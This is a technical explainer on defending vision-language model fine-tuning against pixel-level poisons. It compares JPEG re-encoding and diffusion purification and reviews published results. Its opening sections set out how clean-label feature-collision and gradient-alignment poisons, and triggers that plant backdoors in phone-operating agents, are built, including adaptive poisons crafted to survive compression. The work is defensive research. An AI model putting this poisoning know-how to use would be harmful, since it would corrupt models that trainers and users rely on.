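# JPEG compression and diffusion denoising of training images before vision-language fine-tuning

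## Hidden perturbations in fine-tuning images, and the case for altering every image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and writes text. People adapt these models by fine-tuning them on images paired with text, and many of those images come from the web, public repositories or outside contributors. A poison is a training example altered or added to make the trained model behave as someone other than the trainer intends. Some poisons change pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. One defence is to alter every image before fine-tuning. The trainer can re-encode each image as a lossy JPEG, which rounds away fine variation. The trainer can also use diffusion purification, which adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into plausible pictures. Both methods rely on the hidden change being more fragile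 than the picture.

### How a VLM learns from an image

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the content of each patch. A small connector converts the features into a form that a language model can process alongside words, and the language model writes the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA this way. They connected the encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to the language model Vicuna through a single matrix W. The encoder turns an image X into features Z = g(X), and the connector turns these into H = W·Z, a sequence of vectors of the same size as word vectors. The language model then processes them like the rest of its input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, still presents LLaVA as the minimal template, and the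 Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts in a much larger model.

Visual instruction tuning means fine-tuning a VLM on images paired with instructions and desired answers. Liu and colleagues made 158,000 such examples by giving a text-only version of GPT-4 the captions and object positions of existing photos and asking it to write conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions. During training, the model predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and only the answer counts towards the loss, the error that training reduces. Each step therefore adjusts the weights to make the answer more probable given the image's features and the question. The procedure doesn't check that those features match what a person would see in the picture.

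Projects differ in which weights they train. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector alone, then the connector and the language model together, and kept the encoder frozen throughout. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. *Read Before You Use* (2026) applies LoRA to the language model inside Qwen3-VL and freezes both the encoder and the connector. The Qwen Team, by contrast, first trained only the connector and then every parameter, including the encoder's. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares frozen, trainable and mixed arrangements on the same models.

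Freezing the encoder makes a poisoning attack easier, even though poison can't corrupt the encoder itself. A frozen encoder is a fixed function from pixels to features, so anyone with a copy can compute in advance which features the training run will receive. The parts of the model that do change then learn to attach the wrong text to those features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain why freezing helps the attacker of an image classifier in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. When the feature layers are fixed, training can fit the poison only by moving the boundary between classes, which may also put the attacker's target image in the wrong class because its features lie close to the poison's. When every layer can change, training can instead adjust the early layers until the poison's features return to the region of its own class.

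### Two ways to make a pixel-level poison

A pixel-level poison changes pixel values slightly, leaving the picture looking the same. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Studies often set it at 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, or 8/255 when pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, which is about 3 per cent of the range. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and the attacker may adjust all of them, each in whichever direction helps. The combined effect on the features can be large even though no single change is visible.

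Feature collision gives an image of one concept the features of another. Shafahi and colleagues introduced it for classifiers, and Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, brought it to visual instruction tuning. The attacker takes a photo x_d of concept A and a photo x_o of concept B, and searches for an altered photo x_p that solves

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖ subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ ε,

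where F is the vision encoder. The first expression is the distance between the features of the two pictures. The second is the largest difference at any single pixel value between the altered photo and the original. The search proceeds by projected gradient descent: compute how the feature distance responds to each pixel value, move every value slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, and pull back any value that has strayed beyond ε. Xu and colleagues repeat this 2,000 times for each image, in steps of a fifth and later a tenth of one brightness level.

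In one of their attacks, the attacker starts with a photo of Joe Biden, has a VLM caption it, and has a language model rephrase the caption so that it names Biden. The attacker then alters the photo until its features resemble those of a photo of Donald Trump. A reviewer sees a picture of Biden with a caption about Biden, and has nothing to correct. During training, however, the language model receives features like Trump's together with an answer that names Biden. If the training set contains enough of these pairs, a user can later upload an ordinary photo of Trump, ask who it is, and get the answer "Joe Biden".

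This is a clean-label poison, meaning its text correctly describes what a person sees in the image. An attacker could teach the same association by captioning a photo of Trump with Biden's name, but anyone who looked at the pair would notice the wrong name. Xu and colleagues argue that this difference matters especially in fine-tuning, where datasets tend to be of higher quality than uncurated pretraining data.

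To use feature collision, an attacker needs only the vision encoder from the victim's model. An attacker who does not know which encoder the trainer will use has to guess, and different encoders produce different features for the same image. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem for classifiers by optimizing against several networks at once and normalizing the distances so that no single network dominates.

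Gradient alignment starts from the effect of an image on the weights. Training moves the weights in small steps, and the gradient of the loss on the current examples sets the direction of each step. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, who also worked on image classifiers, begin with what the attacker would ideally do: choose the perturbations so that the model, once the victim has finished training it, misclassifies a chosen target image. Solving that directly would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through the entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. They use a shortcut. They compute the gradient that would arise if the attacker could simply insert the target image with the wrong label, g_target. Then they alter the poisons, which keep their correct labels, until the poisons' combined gradient g_poison points the same way. The quantity they minimize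 is

1 − ⟨g_target, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_target‖ · ‖g_poison‖),

that is, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It reaches zero when the directions coincide.

This works because a gradient-descent step of size η on the poisons changes the attacker's loss by roughly −η⟨g_target, g_poison⟩. When the inner product is positive, a step that fits the poisons better also lowers the attacker's loss. The estimate holds only near the weights at which the attacker computed the gradients. The model's weights move away from that point during training, so good alignment at the start does not guarantee that the attack will succeed.

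*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) applies gradient alignment to current VLMs. It attacks direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of a better and a worse answer and is related to visual instruction tuning but distinct from it. The attacker needs the weights of the whole starting model, which is realistic when those weights are public. But the method does not require the features the attacker set to stay fixed during training, because the gradient accounts for the layers that training changes.

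### What the perturbation is for

An attacker may poison training images to make the model give a specific wrong answer, as in the Biden example. The user's image is ordinary, and the attacker wants the model to answer other questions as before so that routine tests don't detect the poisoning. Besides wrong names, Xu and colleagues also try to make a model describe junk food as healthy and nutritious, in fluent prose that a user might believe.

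Another aim is to plant a trigger that switches the model's behaviour. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who publishes a dataset in a public repository and waits for others to train on it. The attacker wants the resulting model to behave normally on clean inputs and produce a chosen output when the trigger is present. This requires altering both the training data and the image submitted to the finished model, but Geiping and colleagues point out that the attacker need not decide in advance which image to target. Some triggers are small pixel changes, while others are visible marks or belong to generated pictures.

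Image owners use the same techniques in self-defence, adding a pixel-level poison called a protective perturbation to stop others from learning from their images. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defends against someone who collects a person's photos from social media, captions them with the person's name, belongings and relationships, and fine-tunes a VLM on them. The VLM will then reveal these facts to anyone who shows it another photo of that person. The defence resembles feature collision but needs no second picture. It takes the photo's features after the connector, reverses their direction, and alters the photo within ε so that its features move away from the original ones and towards the reversed ones. Across an album, this shift separates the protected photos from the ordinary ones that people later show the model, so the associations learned in fine-tuning fail to carry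 over.

A transformation that removes a saboteur's perturbation may also remove a photo owner's. This affects how to read the field's main measure, the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test cases in which the trained model gives the answer the study counts as the attack's success. For the Biden example, Xu and colleagues count responses to unseen photos of Trump that mention Biden and do not mention Trump. For the junk-food attack, no fixed phrase marks success, so they have GPT-3.5-turbo judge each response. The attacker in both cases is the poisoner, so a transformation that works lowers the ASR. For Miao and colleagues, the attacker is whoever does the fine-tuning and the ASR counts correct answers about the photo owner, so a transformation that removes the perturbation raises the ASR. A model trained only on clean data can also give some of the counted answers, so its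 score is the proper baseline.

The poison rate is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean training examples. Xu and colleagues use this definition, so 50 poisons beside 3,500 clean pairs make 1.4 per cent. Geiping and colleagues instead report poisons as a share of the whole training set, which gives nearly the same figure at such low rates. The share of images with protective perturbations can be much higher, because an owner may alter every photo in an album. Miao and colleagues vary this share from none to all.

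### The trainer's position

A trainer who worries about pixel-level poisons does not know whether the dataset contains any, which images they are or what they are meant to teach the model. Checking captions does not help, because the captions are correct. Software can search for images whose features are unusual for the dataset, but when Jian and Yang tried three such filters on their own poisons, even the best did little better than random selection. The trainer therefore applies a transformation T to every image once, offline, leaves the text unchanged, and fine-tunes on the results. This defeats feature collision if the features of T(x_p) are closer to those of the picture a person sees than to those of the picture the attacker chose. It defeats gradient alignment if training on T(x_p) no longer moves the weights in the direction the attacker intended.

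The drawback of altering every image is that the clean ones change too. In the example of 50 poisons beside 3,500 clean pairs, the trainer alters 70 harmless images for each harmful one. Experiments do not always reproduce the trainer's situation. Jian and Yang, for instance, compressed only the images they knew to be poisons, but a real trainer would not know which those are.

According to Miao and colleagues, most defences against the manipulation of VLMs apply at test time, when someone submits an altered image to the finished model. Shafahi and colleagues call such attacks evasion. A test-time defence cleans each incoming image while the user waits, and it relies on the weights being sound. It cannot counter a targeted poison, because the user's photo of Trump is unaltered and the false association is in the weights. Cleaning the training set, however, does not protect against images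 altered after the model is in use. Success in one setting is also weak evidence of success in the other, because a test-time method has to restore the right answer for a single image under fixed weights, whereas faint remnants of the perturbation in many poisoned images may add up during training.

The case for altering every image depends on how far doing so lowers the ASR at poison rates an attacker could plausibly reach. The drawbacks are the computing time needed to process a whole dataset and the loss of detail in clean images, such as small print that the paired answer still quotes. The defence may also fail against an attacker who expects the transformation T. Such an attacker can make an adaptive poison by minimizing ‖F(T(x_p)) − F(x_o)‖, which favours perturbations that survive T. However, the trainer chooses T after the poisons are already in circulation, so the attacker has to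 guess both the method and its settings.

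## JPEG re-encoding: what it removes and how far it has reduced attack success

JPEG rounds away more fine variation at lower values of the quality factor Q, which ranges from 1 to 100. In experiments on poisoned VLMs, re-encoding largely stopped some attacks but left others effective. The format's arithmetic shows which perturbations re-encoding can remove.

### How JPEG rounds an image

The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one luminance value, which measures brightness, and two chroma values, which measure colour. Luminance is

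Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

and the chroma values Cb and Cr measure how far blue and red differ from it. Many encoders then average each chroma channel over squares of 2 by 2 pixels. This step, chroma subsampling, relies on the fact that people notice fine differences in brightness more readily than fine differences in colour.

Next, the encoder divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform. The transform describes the block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. The weight of each pattern is its coefficient:

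F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16],

where the sum runs over the 64 positions in the block, f(x,y) is the value in column x and row y, and u and v run from 0 to 7. C(0) is 1/√2, and C equals 1 for every other index. The index u counts the half-cycles of the pattern across the block, and v counts those down it. F(0,0) is therefore eight times the block's average value, and F(7,7) measures the finest checkerboard. So far the block has lost nothing, because the 64 coefficients determine the 64 values exactly.

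The loss comes from quantization. A quantization table assigns a step q to each of the 64 coefficients. The encoder divides each coefficient by its step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. The decoder multiplies it by q again, so the coefficient comes back as

F′(u,v) = q · round(F(u,v) / q).

With a quantisation step of 99, a coefficient of 40 becomes 0 and one of 60 becomes 99. The decoder then reverses the cosine transform and the colour conversion, and the model trains on the resulting pixels.

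The quality factor, Q, scales the table. Programs that follow the common libjpeg convention start from an example table in the JPEG standard, whose luminance steps run from 10 to 121. They compute a scale s, which is 200 − 2Q when Q is at least 50 and 5000/Q when it is lower. Each step is then s per cent of its example value, rounded, with a minimum of 1. Q=50 leaves the table as it is, Q=75 halves the steps and Q=25 doubles them. Some programs use their own tables, so two files saved at "quality 75" may have lost different amounts of detail.

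### What survives of a perturbation of 8

Suppose an attacker adds 8 to or subtracts 8 from each luminance value in a block, choosing each sign at random, so the changes have a standard deviation of 8. The cosine transform preserves the block's total energy and spreads random noise evenly across the 64 coefficients, so the change in each coefficient also has a standard deviation of 8. The quantization steps, however, differ greatly between coefficients.

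In a smooth part of a photo, such as clear sky, most of the original coefficients are close to zero. JPEG rounds a change to one of them back to zero unless the change exceeds half the quantization step. For five coefficients, the table below shows how large a change must be to survive rounding and the approximate share of random ±8 patterns that produce a change that large.

| Coefficient | Pattern | Step at Q=50 | Change needed | Share surviving | Step at Q=75 | Change needed | Share surviving |
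|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(1,0) | One side brighter than the other | 11 | 5.5 | 49% | 6 | 3 | 71% |
| F(4,0) | Two cycles of stripes | 24 | 12 | 13% | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| F(3,3) | Medium checkerboard | 29 | 14.5 | 7% | 15 | 7.5 | 35% |
| F(7,0) | Finest stripes | 61 | 30.5 | Almost none | 31 | 15.5 | 5% |
| F(7,7) | Finest checkerboard | 99 | 49.5 | None in practice | 50 | 25 | 0.2% |

Summing the shares for all 64 coefficients shows that about 6 coefficients per block survive at Q=50 and about 14 at Q=75. At both settings, these are mostly low-frequency patterns, which change slowly across the block. Moving from Q=75 to Q=50 mainly removes middle frequencies, because Q=75 already removes nearly all of the highest ones.

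An attacker designs the perturbation rather than drawing it at random, so it can survive compression at Q=50 with only part of the budget. Brightening the left half of a block by one level and darkening the right half by the same amount changes F(1,0) by 7.2, which is enough to survive and uses an eighth of the budget. Preserving the finest checkerboard requires the full 8 levels at every pixel in the block, which changes F(7,7) by about 53, just over the 49.5 required. For the coefficient with the largest step, 121, even the whole budget is too small.

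JPEG removes fine changes in colour more readily than fine changes in brightness. Independent random changes of ±8 in the red, green and blue channels produce a standard deviation of about 5.3 in luminance and, after subsampling, about 2.5 in each chroma channel. The smallest step in the standard's chroma table is 17 at Q=50, so a chroma coefficient near zero must change by about 8.5 to avoid being rounded to zero. A perturbation that shifts the colour of a whole area can still survive, because its effect adds up within the block.

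A perturbation is more likely to survive in textured parts of a photo, such as grass or hair, where the original coefficients are often large and may lie anywhere between two multiples of the quantization step q. A change much smaller than q/2 can then push a coefficient over a rounding boundary, which moves the decoded value by a full step. If every position between two multiples is equally likely, a change of size d does this with probability d/q, so the average movement is d. Rounding therefore makes the perturbation noisier in these areas but does not shrink it on average. The faint remnants can add up over many poisoned images during training.

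The effect of re-encoding also depends on whether the photo was already compressed. Most photos on the web are JPEGs, so their coefficients lie close to multiples of the steps in some quantization table. If an attacker alters such a photo and saves it in a lossless format, re-encoding it with the same table and block boundaries restores each coefficient unless the change exceeds half a step. This holds in textured areas too. The protection weakens if someone has cropped or resized the photo, because the new blocks no longer line up with the old ones. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) starts from a related idea. Most image classifiers learn from JPEGs, and an image with a small perturbation is unlikely to be one that JPEG can produce, so compressing it again may remove part of the perturbation.

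Measurements on real poisons agree with the general picture. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examines poisons against textual inversion, a method for teaching a text-to-image model a new concept from a few pictures. Before compression, the distribution of pixel changes had two peaks, as expected when an optimizer pushes most values towards the positive or negative limit of the budget. After compression at Q=25, the differences from the clean images had a single bell-shaped peak, which the paper interprets as random compression error replacing the poison signal. A weak low-frequency pattern could still remain, however, because the distribution shows how often each size of change occurs but not where the changes are. The paper also found that compression moved the frequencies of the poisoned images' internal representations towards those of clean images, which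 is better evidence that the poison had lost strength.

### Resizing, blur and bit depth

The cosine patterns have a fixed size in pixels, so the same JPEG setting acts on different details depending on when the trainer resizes the image. Suppose the vision encoder takes 336 by 336 pixels and the photo measures 1,344 by 1,344. Stripes that repeat every 8 pixels in the photo will repeat every 2 pixels after shrinking, the finest stripes the encoder can receive. If the trainer re-encodes the photo before shrinking it, these stripes complete one cycle per block and fall on F(2,0), where the step at Q=50 is only 10, so much of a perturbation at that scale survives. If the trainer shrinks the photo first, the same stripes fall mainly on F(7,0), where the step is 61.

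Re-encoding images after resizing them removes more of the perturbation that would reach the VLM than re-encoding them before, but it also removes more of the image's own detail at that scale. When the attacker supplies images already at the vision encoder's input size, training doesn't shrink them, so the order doesn't matter. The strength of the defence depends on both the quality factor and the image size at the time of encoding, so a study needs to report both.

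Resizing alone works differently from JPEG. Shrinking an image removes patterns too fine for the new pixel grid and keeps broader ones. If an attacker computes the perturbation at the vision encoder's input size, its patterns are broad enough to survive the shrinking.

Blur reduces each frequency by a fixed proportion, whatever its strength. A blur that cuts the finest patterns to a fifth weakens the picture's edges as much as the perturbation, and the remaining fifth of the perturbation still pushes the features in the attacker's direction. JPEG rounds coefficients, so the large ones produced by a sharp edge survive, while a weak perturbation at the same frequency in a smooth area disappears completely. This selectivity is the main reason to prefer JPEG to a simple blur.

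Bit-depth reduction also rounds, but it rounds each pixel value separately, so unlike JPEG it does not treat fine patterns differently from coarse ones. Reducing a colour channel from 8 bits to 5 leaves levels about 8 apart, so a change of 8 moves nearly every pixel to the neighbouring level and the perturbation survives. Reducing it to 3 bits leaves levels about 36 apart. A change of 8 then moves only about 22 per cent of pixels to another level, but smooth areas break into visible bands.

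### Poisoned instruction data

Xu and colleagues tested JPEG on their feature-collision attack, Shadowcast, in the setting closest to the trainer's. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on about 3,500 clean pairs of images and detailed descriptions. They kept the vision encoder frozen and adapted the language model with LoRA in a single pass over the data. The attack used 5 to 200 poisoned samples with a perturbation budget of ε=8.

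Two of Xu and colleagues' four tasks replace a name or label: the Biden attack and one that makes the model identify a car's check-engine light as a low-fuel light. The other two teach a misleading account: the junk-food attack and one that presents video games as good for children's physical health. For each task, they measured the attack success rate on 200 new, unaltered images of the original subject.

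Without JPEG, 30 poisoned images, a poisoning rate below 1 per cent, gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 60 per cent on the label tasks. Above 50 poisoned images, or 1.4 per cent, the ASR exceeded 95 per cent for the Biden task and 80 per cent for the warning light task. A defence therefore has to counter a strong attack. Each poisoned image took an average of 86 seconds to make on a single graphics card, so an attacker can quickly add more if each one becomes weaker.

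Xu and colleagues then compressed the training images and fine-tuned the model again. The attack remained effective in three of the four tasks. When they crafted the poisons to account for JPEG compression, the attack success rate rose in most cases.

Their result is strong evidence against relying on an ordinary JPEG pass to stop such poisons, but it gives a trainer little help in choosing a setting because the description of the test omits the quality factor. It is also unclear which images were compressed. The main text describes compressing all training examples, as a trainer would do, while the figure's caption mentions only the poison images. If the caption is correct, the clean images kept their original quality and the experiment did not test the effect of compressing them too.

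The video-game task needs a separate baseline because LLaVA-1.5 described gaming as good for physical health on about half of the test images even when trained only on clean data. Completely removing the poison would therefore leave an ASR near 50 per cent. On the Biden task, the clean model has no comparable tendency to give the attacker's answer, so an ASR of 50 per cent would mean that much of the attack had survived.

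Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned with random resizing and cropping, a common way to vary training images. All four attacks remained effective, even when the attacker had not prepared for these changes. JPEG did somewhat better, since it disrupted the attack in one task. This fits the mechanics above, because resizing and cropping mostly move and rescale a perturbation, whereas JPEG erases some of its components.

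Lowering Q can make a measurable difference. In their work on protective perturbations, Miao and colleagues found that compression at Q=50 weakened the protection more than compression at Q=75. Those perturbations had a different aim and altered a much larger share of images, but the result also comes from VLM fine-tuning and is in the direction expected from the quantization table.

### Poisoned preference data

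Jian and Yang report a second direct test, on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Their poisoned examples keep the text correct. In one task, the attacker takes a photo of a blue car, with "blue" as the better answer and "red" as the worse, and alters the photo so that training on it pushes the model towards calling red cars blue. The second task aims to make the model call red traffic lights green, and the third again aims to make it identify Trump as Biden.

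The defence experiments used Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters. The clean training set contained 12,283 preference pairs over 5,392 images. The following results, obtained without any defence, show that the perturbation itself causes the attack.

| Task | Poison rate | ASR with crafted perturbations | ASR with random perturbations | ASR with clean training only |
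|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump to Biden | 2% | 79.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Red car to blue | 5% | 66.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Red light to green | 2% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The random perturbations within the same budget as the crafted ones had almost no effect. To defeat the attack, JPEG therefore has to destroy the structure that the optimizer built into the pixels, but it does not have to restore the original pixels. It may leave behind a good deal of random error without causing this kind of harm.

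JPEG compression affected the three attacks differently at poison rates from 1 to 8 per cent. The identity attack still reached a high attack success rate at moderate poison rates. The traffic-light attack needed more poisons than it did without JPEG, but then also succeeded often. The car-colour attack largely failed, even at the higher poison rates. Jian and Yang suggest that the car-colour perturbations are less robust to the loss of frequency information.

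That suggestion is plausible, but it does not explain why the optimizer produced a more fragile perturbation for cars. Chroma subsampling cannot be the whole reason, because the traffic-light task also depends on colour and its attack survived JPEG better. Initial strength does not explain the pattern either, since the traffic-light attack was the strongest of the three without JPEG but its success rate fell more than the identity attack's. If JPEG stops one poison, a trainer cannot safely conclude that it will stop another, even one made by the same method for the same model.

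The traffic-light result also shows that an attacker who knows nothing about JPEG can respond by raising the poison rate. In this dataset, a rate of 2 per cent is about 246 preference pairs, and 5 per cent is about 614. Several pairs may share one image, so a higher rate does not always require a matching number of new pictures. The attacker in this experiment used no more than 248 traffic-light photos. A defence that only raises the number of poisons needed helps most when the trainer limits how much any one contributor can add.

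Random resizing or cropping gave a partly similar result. The identity attack reached an attack success rate of about 90 per cent at a poison rate of 3 per cent. The traffic-light attack reached a similar level at a poison rate of 4 per cent, compared with 2 per cent without the defence.

Jian and Yang compressed only the poisons, so their experiment does not measure how well the model learns when JPEG has altered its whole training set. Accuracy on unaltered photos of Biden, blue cars and green lights stayed stable, but this shows only that the compressed poisons did not make those answers worse. Compressing only the poisons also gives them a texture that distinguishes them from the clean examples. That could change how the model learns from them, but the experiment does not show whether it would make learning easier or harder.

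The paper also does not give the fixed quality factor it used, so readers cannot tell whether the identity attack withstood severe compression or a setting so mild that it removed little. Testing several quality factors, with every training image compressed, would settle both points. A matching run on compressed images without the attacker's perturbations would also show how often the model gives the attacker's answer without the attack.

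Preference training also differs from visual instruction tuning in that gradient alignment, the method behind DPOison-VL, worked far better than feature collision. At the same poison rates and before any compression, feature collision reached an attack success rate of only 12.5 per cent on the identity task and about 2 per cent on the other two. The JPEG results therefore come from perturbations built for preference training and may not carry over to those built to imitate another picture's features.

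### Compression of screenshots at test time

*Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang et al., 2025) describes an attack on VLMs that operate mobile phones. The attack again uses gradient alignment to alter training screenshots within a budget of ε=8, and leaves the instructions and answers unchanged. After fine-tuning, a small mark on the screen makes the agent take an action the attacker chose, such as uploading a photo.

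In Wang and colleagues' test of common image distortions, JPEG lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 87.37 to 83.49 per cent, resizing lowered it to 82.15 per cent, and cropping lowered it to 73.08 per cent. The test concerns the robustness of the trigger, and they attribute the effect of cropping to partial removal of the mark. This suggests that the test distorted the screenshots given to the finished agent, after training on the hidden perturbations was complete, so the JPEG result may not show that poisoned training images withstand re-encoding. A mark in a compact patch of the screen is also much easier for JPEG to preserve than a faint pattern.

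In this test, JPEG compression lowered the agent's rate of correct actions on screenshots without the mark from 93.88 to 89.76 per cent. This loss of about 4 percentage points was as large as the fall in the ASR. Once a backdoor is in the weights, mild compression of incoming images gives little protection against a trigger of this kind.

### Earlier results from image classifiers

Researchers tested JPEG compression as a defense for image classifiers for years before applying it to poisoned VLMs. The early work concerned adversarial examples, which are images altered at test time to fool a trained model. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* used perturbations from the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value once, by the same amount, in the direction that increases the model's error. JPEG often restored the correct answer when the perturbation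 was small, but it stopped working as the perturbation grew. The paper concludes that JPEG cannot guard against such images by itself.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes an even less encouraging result by Kurakin and colleagues. With perturbations of 16 levels, JPEG at Q=10 undid at most 30 per cent of the successful attacks. The quantization steps at Q=10 are five times as large as at Q=50, so compression should erase most fine patterns even at that perturbation strength. Part of the failure may have come from the compression itself, which can damage a picture enough to cause a wrong answer. Kurakin and colleagues did not measure accuracy on ordinary images at Q=10, so the experiment cannot separate errors caused by this damage from errors caused by perturbations that survived compression.

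JPEG looked much stronger against one kind of training poison, the unlearnable example. This is an image with a protective perturbation that predicts the label so well that a classifier relies on it and learns little about the picture. The classifier then performs badly on ordinary test images, which lack the perturbation. The person training the classifier wants accuracy to recover, so higher accuracy means the defence has worked.

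Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tested 12 methods for making images unlearnable and found all of them vulnerable to simple compression. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, compression restored the classifier's accuracy to 81.73 per cent on average, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The result overturned the common belief at the time that no practical defence against such perturbations existed. The average is for the compression defence across all 12 methods, not for JPEG at one quality factor.

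Two differences limit how far this success applies to a VLM. The first is the type of attack. Unlearnable examples add a shortcut that is easier to learn than the image content, so compression can defeat them by weakening the shortcut until the content is easier to learn. A targeted poison teaches one narrow association, which the clean examples may not contradict. The second is image size. A JPEG block spans a quarter of the width of a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image but only about a fortieth of the width of a 336-by-336-pixel image. The broad patterns that JPEG preserves within a block are therefore small details of the larger image, which gives an attacker far more room for perturbations that survive compression.

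*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that earlier invisible triggers for classifiers, which were not designed to survive compression, also fail under lossy compression. One of these attacks, FTrojan, hides its trigger in an image's frequencies. It remained highly vulnerable to JPEG re-compression even when the attacker inserted the trigger before the image's first compression. A signal placed in the frequency domain therefore survives only if it is strong enough, at the frequencies it uses, to withstand JPEG's rounding.

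Later protective perturbations have exploited this point. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) presents FUSE, which spreads the perturbation across the full range of frequencies, whereas earlier methods concentrated it in a narrower band. In the classifier experiments, accuracy stayed near random guessing over a wide range of JPEG quality levels, even when the defence also filtered out high frequencies. Compression can erase the fine part of such a perturbation, but the coarse part remains and still provides a shortcut. Removing the coarse part would require quantisation steps large enough to also erase the picture's own broad, faint shading.

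The paper also includes an initial experiment on CLIP in which only the last block of the image encoder and the layer that pools its output remained trainable. The perturbations affected how the model matched images with text. CLIP is closer to a VLM than a ten-class classifier is, but it does not write answers, and the experiment did not involve instruction tuning.

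## Diffusion purification: how noising and denoising remove a perturbation

JPEG applies the same rounding rule to every photo, so a perturbation made of coarse patterns can survive it. A diffusion model has learned from many images which patterns tend to occur together. On small image classifiers, diffusion purification has cut the success rate of strong poisoning attacks to a few per cent, but JPEG has often done about as well. The result of diffusion purification depends on what the model has learned, because the added noise alone does not erase a perturbation.

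### Adding noise and taking it away

The forward step mixes an image x with noise n:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · n.

The pixel values of x run from −1 to 1, and n contains an independent standard normal draw for each pixel value. The diffusion step t usually runs from 1 to 1,000. ᾱ_t is the product of (1−β_s) over all steps s up to t, where β_s is the variance of the noise added at step s. In the usual linear schedule, β_s rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, so ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The noise level, t*, is the step at which the trainer stops adding noise and starts removing it.

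Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, write out what happens when the image also carries a perturbation δ:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √ᾱ_t · δ + √(1−ᾱ_t) · n.

The forward step covers both the picture and the perturbation with noise. It also shrinks them by the same factor, so neither becomes weaker relative to the other.

The reverse process relies on a neural network that estimates the noise in x_t. To train it, developers add known noise to clean images and minimize the squared difference between the true noise n and the network's estimate n̂(x_t, t). To purify an image, the trainer starts from x_t at t = t* and repeats

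x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · n̂(x_t, t)] + σ_t · z

until t reaches 0. Here α_t is 1−β_t, z is fresh random noise, and σ_t sets its strength. Each step removes a small part of the estimated noise and, except at the end, adds a little new noise. The output is one of many pictures that could have produced the noisy image. Where the noise has covered a detail, the model supplies a plausible substitute, which may differ from the original.

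### DiffPure and the choice of noise level

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced this procedure as DiffPure, a test-time defence for image classifiers, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They prove that adding noise to both clean and perturbed images shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a measure of how easily one can tell the two apart, unless the distributions are already equal. Once the distributions are nearly the same, a model that turns noisy clean images back into clean ones should do nearly the same for noisy perturbed ones.

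Noise also destroys the picture. Nie and colleagues bound the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + r · C + γ · C_s.

Here r is the noise's standard deviation relative to the image, √((1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) at t = t*. C is slightly more than √(2d) for an image with d pixel values, γ is half the negative logarithm of ᾱ_t, and C_s reflects an assumed limit on the network's output. The last two terms grow with t*, so preserving the picture requires a small t*.

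The bound includes ‖δ‖ at full length whatever the value of t*, so it does not show that purification shortens the perturbation. It also does not identify the best t*. At t=100 on the linear schedule, the middle term alone is more than seven times as long as a perturbation that changes every pixel value by 8 grey levels. The theory explains why t* has to be a compromise, but finding the best value takes experiments.

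Nie and colleagues searched for the best t* by attacking classifiers with methods that took the purifier into account. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy on attacked images first rose and then fell. With ε=8 and t*=0.1 (step 100 of 1,000), one classifier correctly labelled 70.64 per cent of attacked images and 89.02 per cent of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, which has larger photos and 1,000 classes, they used t*=0.15 against a weaker perturbation of ε=4. A standard classifier correctly labelled 40.93 per cent of attacked images and 67.79 per cent of ordinary ones.

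The noise level could be far higher when the task was to tell whether a person in a portrait wore glasses. At t*=0.5, the classifier still labelled 93.77 per cent of ordinary portraits correctly. The best noise level therefore depends on the visual detail the task requires as well as the strength of the perturbation. The answers in a VLM's training data may mention any part of a picture, so a noise level that preserves one broad label may be too high for visual instruction tuning.

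### What the noise leaves of a perturbation of 8

At t=100 on the linear schedule, √ᾱ_t is 0.947 and √(1−ᾱ_t) is 0.321, so the ratio of noise to image is r = 0.321/0.947 = 0.339. The scale from −1 to 1 spans 255 grey levels, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 levels relative to the image. This is enough to hide a perturbation of 8 levels at any single pixel. At t=250, the standard deviation is about 122 levels.

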